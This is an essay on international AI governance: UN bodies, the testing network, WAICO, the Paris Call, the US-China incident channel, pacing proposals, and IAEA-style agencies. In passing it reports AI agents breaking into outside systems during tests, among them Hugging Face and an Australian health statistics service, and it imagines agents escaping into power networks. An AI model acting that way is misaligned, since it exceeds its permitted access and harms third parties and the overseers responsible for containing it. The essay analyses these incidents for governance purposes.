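Not every member wants common methods to lead to identical oversight. After a leaders' meeting in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A network can still function with these differences, since two governments can agree that a model is good at hacking but disagree about whether to allow it.

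The network depends on the capacity of its institutes. The United States has most of the leading developers, but according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), its institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. In their survey of 24 countries, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found most fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance, so many of these governments probably need engineers more than another forum.

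Testers could also tell one another about their mistakes. The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta had the same cause at the same supplier, and AISI had an incident of its own. Prompt reports of such faults would make the network worth having even if its members never agreed on a single score. As with the panel, though, membership gives an institute no right to see a model, and agencies with powers to verify would be a different kind of body.

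### Summits, dialogues and rival clubs

The AI summits began quickly and then lost direction. Britain held the first, on safety, in 2023 and invited China, a decision the Carnegie Endowment considers prudent. Seoul followed in 2024. The third, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, ended with a leaders' declaration called "Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet", according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that neither the United States nor Britain signed it. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and Geneva will host the next in June 2027. The series has no permanent secretariat and each host chooses the theme, so nobody is responsible for checking whether governments kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

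The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is more firmly established, because the resolution that created the scientific panel also requires the Dialogue to meet every year. The General Assembly chose Geneva for the first session, in July 2026, and New York for the second, in 2027. Every UN member can attend to hear and discuss the panel's findings, but the Dialogue takes no binding decisions.

Britain wants a firmer political agreement from the G20. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends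 and stays out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

The third guardrail is the most demanding, since it would open companies to outside checks in every G20 country. It also needs the most detail, because the proposal does not yet specify who counts as an independent expert or what happens when a developer refuses entry.

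G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. He also has to win over President Trump, who posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Still, AISI can publish its standards and help other institutes use them whether or not Trump signs anything in Manchester. People who defend having many small bodies have this kind of progress in mind.

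China has gone furthest towards a new organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the launch the next day and said every nation needed a seat at the table. Eight more states, among them Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38.

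WAICO is not yet fully operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, making China the first of the 38 to do so. Preparations for full operation were still under way a few days later, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

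The organisation's planned work is mainly about development. It will help members exchange technology, align national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Its founding agreement mentions safety, but its founders have announced nothing like a testing programme or an incident line. It could still be useful for risk management, because countries that want help with AI have a reason to attend and could discuss the risks while they are there.

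The Business Times' *Waico* described WAICO as a Chinese "club" that could shape how the world uses AI even without formal authority. No G7 or EU country had joined at the time. Beijing invited the European Commission to join in the autumn (Zerkalo.az, *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*), and its ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States in November (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). The EU has joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips, which observers see as a rival to WAICO.

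The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that in a regime complex, where several institutions overlap, a government that dislikes one institution can turn to another or found its own, and that rivals such as the United States and China are especially likely to do so. Two separate clubs for technology and trade are tolerable, but two incompatible systems for reporting dangerous AI failures would be much worse, because a warning sent through one might never reach the members of the other.

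### The Paris Call

Companies are not members of most of these forums, but some have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it along with ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into four months earlier.

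BetaKit reported that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The French presidency added that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. If the companies follow through, a regulator in Oslo or Manama could look up how a model performed without negotiating with its developer, which would help countries that have no testers of their own.

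Libnanews noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not signed. Google's absence matters because it had kept quiet about its own model's intrusions, whereas OpenAI had warned Hugging Face before any such pledge existed. So far, the call loosely binds some companies that were already fairly willing to talk, though new signatories can still join.

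### When a risk falls between bodies

The Carnegie Endowment's main worry about a regime complex is that it has no authoritative institution, or even a coordinator, to align its parts. Several bodies then work on some problems and none on others, and citizens can hardly hold anyone to account. Suppose, for example, that in March 2027 AI agents break into hospital computers across Tanzania. The agents use an open-weight Chinese model and run on rented servers in the Netherlands, and nobody knows who started them.

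| Body | What it could offer | Why it would not take charge |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | An assessment of such attacks in a yearly report | It reviews research and does not respond to emergencies |
| Testing network | Experts who could try to reproduce the agents' behaviour | It develops test methods and has no duty to respond |
| UN Global Dialogue | A place for Tanzania to raise the matter | It meets once a year and cannot give orders |
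| WAICO | Contact between two signatories, Tanzania and China | It has announced no arrangement for incidents |
| Paris Call | A Dutch promise to share information and warnings | No Chinese developer or government has signed it |
| Manchester Compact | Draft standards for reporting incidents | Leaders are not due to agree on it before November 2027 |

Tanzania's computer emergency team would probably help the hospitals by contacting its Dutch counterpart, which could get the servers switched off. But both teams would treat the attack as an ordinary intrusion. Nobody would be responsible for asking the Chinese developer whether its model tends to behave like this, or for warning every other country where people had downloaded it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found some of the clearest gaps in reporting incidents, responding to emergencies, and exchanging risk information across borders.

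Supporters of the regime complex reply first that a single global authority isn't available. The United States has rejected global governance of AI in principle, and an authority without the United States or China would also have gaps. Tanzania gains more from six imperfect bodies than from a perfect authority that is never founded. This is a persuasive reason to begin with small bodies, but it doesn't fill the gap they leave.

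They also think governments can repair the gaps. Carnegie Endowment recommends negotiating shared principles early and including rivals where possible. Principles would help the bodies avoid contradicting one another, but people in Dar es Salaam still wouldn't know whom to call. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh more specifically want joint mechanisms for evaluation, verification and incident response, with responsibilities assigned according to who actually controls models, interfaces and permissions. In the invented case, the developer would have to explain the model and the hosting company would have to cut off the agents. A year earlier, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, had proposed putting the United Nations at the centre of the whole system. The UN would then coordinate the other bodies, but Washington would be unlikely to follow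 its lead.

A technology stability board, an idea from the G7, might be easier to accept. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the bodies that write financial standards. It looks for dangers that individual regulators have missed, coordinates the standard-setters' work, and has its members review one another's performance, but it cannot issue binding orders. An AI version could decide in advance which body handles which kind of incident, and check every year whether any kind is still unassigned. This answers the objection better than shared principles do, because the board would be responsible for finding gaps.

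The Financial Stability Board is an imperfect precedent. It grew out of the smaller Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 set up in 1999 and which did not prevent the 2008 crisis. The board's members also have powers that some AI bodies lack. A bank regulator who agrees to a measure at the board can require banks at home to hold more capital. The EU's AI Office could act similarly, since it can make a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but Britain's AISI can only ask developers to cooperate.

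## The case for a direct understanding between the United States and China

The United States and China have legal authority over most of the companies that build frontier models. A technology stability board could point out gaps between institutions, but it could not make either government fill them. Some people therefore want the two governments to agree directly on a few essentials, starting with a way to warn each other of serious AI accidents, and to leave the wider system for later. The drawback is that other states would hear of an accident only if one of the two passed the warning on.

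The two governments share some fears. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, worries that one power could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI could put biological weapons within reach of small groups. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested similar topics for official talks, including autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments would have these fears even without goodwill between them. If an American company's test agents shut down a hospital in Wuhan, Washington would badly want Beijing to know that it was an accident, whatever it thought of the Chinese government.

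Supporters also argue that narrow measures need little trust. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "parallel" action, in which each country tests and secures its models for its own benefit and tells the other how it does so. If Beijing exaggerated its testing, Washington would lose little, because American tests would still protect Americans. A limit on training, by contrast, would require each side to check that the other kept to it.

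### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American officials came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese officials came from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and the agencies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry.

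The talks soon stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, which let the discussion drift into politics and trade. But the Chinese delegation did include technical ministries, although Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that they had only a supporting role. It adds that China treated AI as one more subject that could steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for security risks. Better-matched experts would not have removed that difference.

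In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, this understanding was not a formal agreement, and neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

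Interest in a direct understanding revived because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences, but none of them was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for official talks.

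Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI. Afterwards, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such a dialogue.

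The first exchange took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as its chairs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the exchange and the follow-up work under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This gives AI risk a regular place on the agenda of two powerful officials. It also ties the subject to tariffs, and the current truce on those expires in January.

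Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. Both governments published lists of results, and the AI items nearly match. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two items but calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and gives the date of the next exchange as "by" November. According to the fact sheet, the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI".

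Because the channel appears on both lists, neither government can easily dismiss it later as the other's invention. But the leaders described their talks differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that a few hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two positions are compatible as long as the governments only talk and send warnings, since neither slows developers.

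### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. Six days later, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

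The best-known result of that meeting rests on one official's account. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement's scope in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

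The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on human control.

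It is also unclear what a human would have to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds could still count as "involved." Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but both presidents are on record as making it.

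It is not publicly known whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. It probably did not happen in Shenzhen, because five days after that summit Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for November. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting that day. They may have met quietly, since China's commerce ministry disclosed the September exchange at a routine press conference. If the round did not take place, the presidents' next chance to revive it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

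### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel exists on paper. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

Specialists have suggested different thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

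A case from June 2026 shows why the choice of threshold matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, Triolo's rule would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have. The lower threshold would produce many more calls, some of them trivial, but the two governments would also catch failures before they did serious damage and get some practice using the channel.

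Triolo expects the channel to need reporting rules in each country and some technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have an incident that affected nuclear command systems go quickly to the two countries' leaders.

It is harder to settle what should follow an alert. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that agents now inside a Chinese power company's network escaped from an American test. The message is valuable if it is true, but an attacker would send the same one. Beijing would want evidence, such as the agents' logs or a way to shut them down, and the American developer might not want to hand these over. EconoTimes describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche points to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. He warns that without shared criteria for alerts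 and responses, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

The armed forces would also want to talk in that situation. At the September summit, the two sides agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Defence officials met on 2 and 3 November to discuss the subject, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), but progress on the memorandum has been slow amid disagreements within the US administration. The governments have not explained how the military line and the AI channel would work together.

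### What rivals can discuss without helping each other compete

Chan expects cooperation to start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but a good deal of safety research is sensitive. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025), joint work can advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. The severity of these risks depends on the subject. The paper finds that research into verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

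Verification research is well suited to joint work between rivals because both need to trust the result. If engineers from only one country design a device that reports what a data centre is doing, officials in the other will suspect it of being used for spying. American and Chinese engineers can design such a device and test it for weaknesses together on ordinary hardware, without using it on a frontier model.

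Many protocols (agreed ways of doing things) reveal little about how capable a model is. After the break-ins of summer 2026, for example, an American laboratory could advise a Chinese one to confirm before every run that the test environment is sealed, and to keep its monitors on during internal tests. That advice would make the Chinese laboratory safer without making its next model any better at hacking.

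Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains knowledge that its developers would rather not spread, and a rival could learn from the score how strong the model is. Two governments could still compare their procedures, as members of the testing network do, while keeping the questions and scores private.

MacCarthy and Schonander would also have the two countries discuss alignment, by which they mean making models do what their users intend. This seems riskier than they acknowledge. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful as a product and as a weapon, so sharing it may help a competitor more than advice on sealing a test environment would.

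### Proposals to pace the frontier

Some people in the AI industry also want governments to agree on the speed of development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. Governments would need these tools for slowing development before they could agree on when to use them.

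Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that American law require frontier companies to assess their models' risks and submit the models to outside testing, with some evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one.

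The 60-day wait is the provision that limits the pace of development. Without it, a company could use a new model to develop its successor before anyone outside the company understood the model's faults. Sixty days is a short time to study such a system, but it is far better than nothing if evaluators already work on site.

These rules would bind American developers whether or not Beijing adopted anything similar, so Amodei's plan depends partly on how much of its lead the United States can give up. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", a single 90-day wait matters little. But the wait would recur with each much stronger model, and the delays would add up if Chinese companies did not wait too.

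Amodei addressed all governments, including China's, at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg reports that he wanted them to begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have so far gone in the opposite order, agreeing on an alert channel before any ban or any means of verifying one. An alert channel is easier to agree on because neither country has to give anything up.

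Altman told the same meeting that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This weakens the common claim that competition leaves a company no choice, though a company that slows down for its own reasons may not do so on request. David Sacks raised a commercial objection, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which echoes the FTC chairman's warning about safety rules that shield companies from competition. This objection applies most strongly to expensive testing requirements. It applies less to the wait, which would hurt the leading companies most because they have much stronger models to hold back.

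### Whether either side would bargain in good faith

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, would like agreements with China that place some constraints on its AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. But he thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

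If he is right about that belief, Beijing has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place. It might sign them to slow the Americans down and then ignore them. Defenders of a direct understanding can answer that the first steps they propose do not depend on Chinese good faith. A warning about an escaped agent is useful even if the government that sends it breaks promises on other subjects, and McGuire himself thinks that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. This answer is a good defence of the incident channel and technical exchanges, but a weak one of coordinated pacing, where a country could lose its lead if the other broke its promise.

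McGuire also wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, and he argues that they would not preclude cooperation on safety. The events of November only partly fit his view. The new chip rules did not stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later, but China's commerce ministry said the rules ran counter to understandings between the two leaders, and the AI dialogue due that month may not have happened. No public evidence links the chip rules to what happened with the dialogue. But the commerce ministry is also involved in the consultations that include the dialogue, which makes the two subjects hard to keep separate.

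Beijing has its own reason for suspicion, because talks about safety could become another way to hold China back. Pakistan's foreign minister, whose country is a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The suspicion has some basis, since a prominent American participant in the debate openly wants an agreement to constrain Chinese AI. Chinese companies also publish the weights of nearly all their models to spread them at home and abroad, so MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure against open models as an attack on its competitiveness.

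They would address this fear by keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. That might well keep China in the talks, but it makes the aim Bessent announced in May harder to achieve, because governments cannot keep a model away from non-state actors once anyone can download it. The two sides could still work on making open-weight models harder to misuse, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, though they describe this as an unsolved technical problem. Until someone solves it, the talks would leave one of the main routes to misuse open.

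The fear of containment is least convincing for incident reports. The companies that disclosed break-ins by their own models in the summer of 2026 were American. If the channel had existed then and the victims had been Chinese, Washington would have had to make most of the embarrassing calls, and Beijing would have gained information without giving up any chips, models or research. A joint limit on training would be much harder to present as harmless to China, because it would favour whichever country was ahead when it took effect.

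## The case for an international agency that sets standards and checks them

A direct understanding between Washington and Beijing would leave other governments dependent on whatever the two chose to pass on. Norway and Finland have proposed something that any government could join. On 21 September 2026, at UN headquarters in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to companies and governments. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

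1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

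Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text is more cautious, because states need only explore the idea and an institution that "enables" verification might employ no inspectors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, described a body that would verify compliance, which is a much stronger demand. The leaders also want mandatory testing, but they address that request to companies, which cannot require their competitors to test.

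The Call is not binding. It does not establish an agency, set thresholds or create a testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold and what the assembled states could do next. OpenAI's leaders were more specific in 2023, when they proposed an agency that would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

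Counts of the signatories differ, partly because the Call remains open to new ones. The list Finland published at the launch has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission in the Dutch government's copy. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

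France came closer in November, when it hosted the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Call for Control, among other efforts, with laying the groundwork. The other five governments that signed in Paris were already on the Finnish list, so the new declaration added France and ten companies.

### Seven kinds of institution

Scholars had been designing such bodies for several years. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorted 49 proposals into seven models. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) summarised four bodies that a group of researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities had devised. Three of these bodies each fit one of the seven models, and the fourth covers two.

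| Model | Function | Precedent | Body described by Ho | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establish agreed facts about risks and benefits | Climate panel (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | Little research on future models; companies hold much of the data |
| Political consensus | Help governments agree on norms | G7, G20, climate conferences | None | Wide membership tends to produce weak, non-binding agreements |
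| Coordination of policy | Align national rules and help states apply them | Civil aviation and maritime organisations | Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement | Monitor compliance and stop dangerous activity | IAEA | The same organisation, if it also monitors | States may refuse such intrusive oversight |
| Emergency response | Warn of incidents and coordinate the reaction | Financial Stability Board | None | Action may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
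| Joint research | Pool talent, computing power and money | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | Needs companies' best models, which could leak |
| Sharing of benefits | Give poorer countries access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | Could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones |

The Call for Control proposes an institution that would coordinate, help with enforcement, and convene governments in an emergency. Some earlier designs combine these jobs in more detail. Chesterman, whose work Maas and Villalobos review, proposed an agency that would write safety standards, warn governments early of emergencies, and develop the forensic skills to identify who was responsible for a "rogue" AI. Tanzania's emergency team could have called such an agency in the hypothetical attack on the country's hospitals. Gutierrez suggested a similar body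 that would issue alerts modelled on Interpol's red notices, with an arbitration board to hear developers who dispute an alert.

### What nuclear inspectors can do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state that accepts full safeguards declares the material it has. Inspectors visit its sites, compare the operator's records with their own measurements, and attach seals and cameras. They can also interview scientists and other staff, but they cannot seize uranium or close a plant. If a state obstructs them, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

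For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency that would both set standards and check whether companies meet them. The agency would start with light checks, comparing what companies had published with what they had promised. For instance, if a company's policy required a certain level of cybersecurity for a dangerous model, the agency could ask an independent auditor whether the company had maintained that level. Remote monitoring would come next, followed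 by visits to the largest data centres.

Belfield thinks that training a frontier model is like enriching uranium, because both need large, expensive and conspicuous facilities. If computing budgets keep growing at the pace of recent years, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Only five to ten companies would be worth watching. AI inspectors would have an easier job than nuclear inspectors in one respect, because fewer companies supply the key technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list, whereas one to three companies control many of the steps in making advanced AI chips.

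The comparison with nuclear material weakens once a model has been trained. Producing more enriched uranium requires more enrichment, but anyone who has a trained model can copy the file with almost no effort or expense. Monitoring data centres therefore does not let an agency control published weights.

Nuclear inspectors also have a stable quantity to look for, because physics determines how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough. The computing power needed for a given AI ability, however, keeps falling as algorithms improve. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if such advances, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

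Inspectors of training runs would also have missed the trouble of summer 2026, because it began during testing. Inspectors who checked how OpenAI contained its tests might have found the problem, but those who only counted its chips would not have.

Maas and Villalobos mention Stewart's suggestion that the IAEA's advisory missions on physical protection, a less famous part of its work, would make a better model. These missions assess how well prepared a country's own regulators are. An AI agency that worked this way would check national regulators, who would remain responsible for checking companies.

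### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, whereas an agency on the IAEA model monitors firms and facilities. Its precedents are the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force has countries examine one another and publishes a list of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with suspicion.

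A hypothetical Gulf state has cheap electricity, several large data centres and one developer that trains models above the agreed threshold. It joins the organisation and, as membership requires, passes a law obliging developers to notify a national regulator before a large training run, admit outside evaluators and report incidents. Two years later, auditors visit the regulator and review its files on the last three runs, so they don't need to see the developer's weights or methods. They find that the law is excellent, but the regulator has only four employees, has never sent the developer a follow-up question, and learned of one run from a press release.

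The auditors list these faults and set a deadline. If the only problem were a shortage of engineers, the organisation could do the monitoring itself, as Trager and colleagues propose for governments that lack the capacity. But if this government prefers a weak regulator and lets the deadline pass, the organisation withdraws the certificate.

The agency has no customs officers, so the penalty depends on its members' trade laws. A German bank may no longer buy the Gulf developer's model. The barriers also cover goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, so a software company in Singapore may no longer build the model into a product for sale in Germany, and it finds another supplier. The developer now loses customers even in countries that had no complaint about its products, which gives it a reason to want a proper regulator at home.

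This has happened in aviation. In May 2021, the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's authority did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The pressure worked, but it took more than two years, even though Mexico badly wanted those routes.

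The United States could easily do without a few new Mexican flights, but few countries could give up American AI so easily. If the United States failed an audit, or more likely refused one, the other members would have to bar ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini or admit that the rule did not apply to the country with most of the leading developers. The sanction is therefore weakest where frontier development is concentrated, though it would still discourage a developer from moving to wherever the rules were loosest.

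### Tying inspection to chips

Belfield proposes three mutually supporting arrangements that would use the supply of chips to put pressure on governments. National laws would require developers to announce large training runs, protect their models from theft, submit to outside tests and, eventually, show that a run was acceptably safe before starting it. An international agency would harmonise these laws and monitor compliance. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

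Article III of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a clause of this type. It places restrictions on exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. An embargo on chips could take effect quite quickly, because chips become outdated so fast that a stockpile would help only for a while. Governments could prepare for an embargo by keeping a registry of who owns which chips. Belfield thinks reports from just six companies would be enough to start the registry.

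Few governments would need to take part, since the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But of these five, only the Netherlands is on the Call's September list of signatories. Most of the governments that want an agency lack the means to enforce its standards. The United States has those means and already restricts chip exports, but it rejects global governance of AI.

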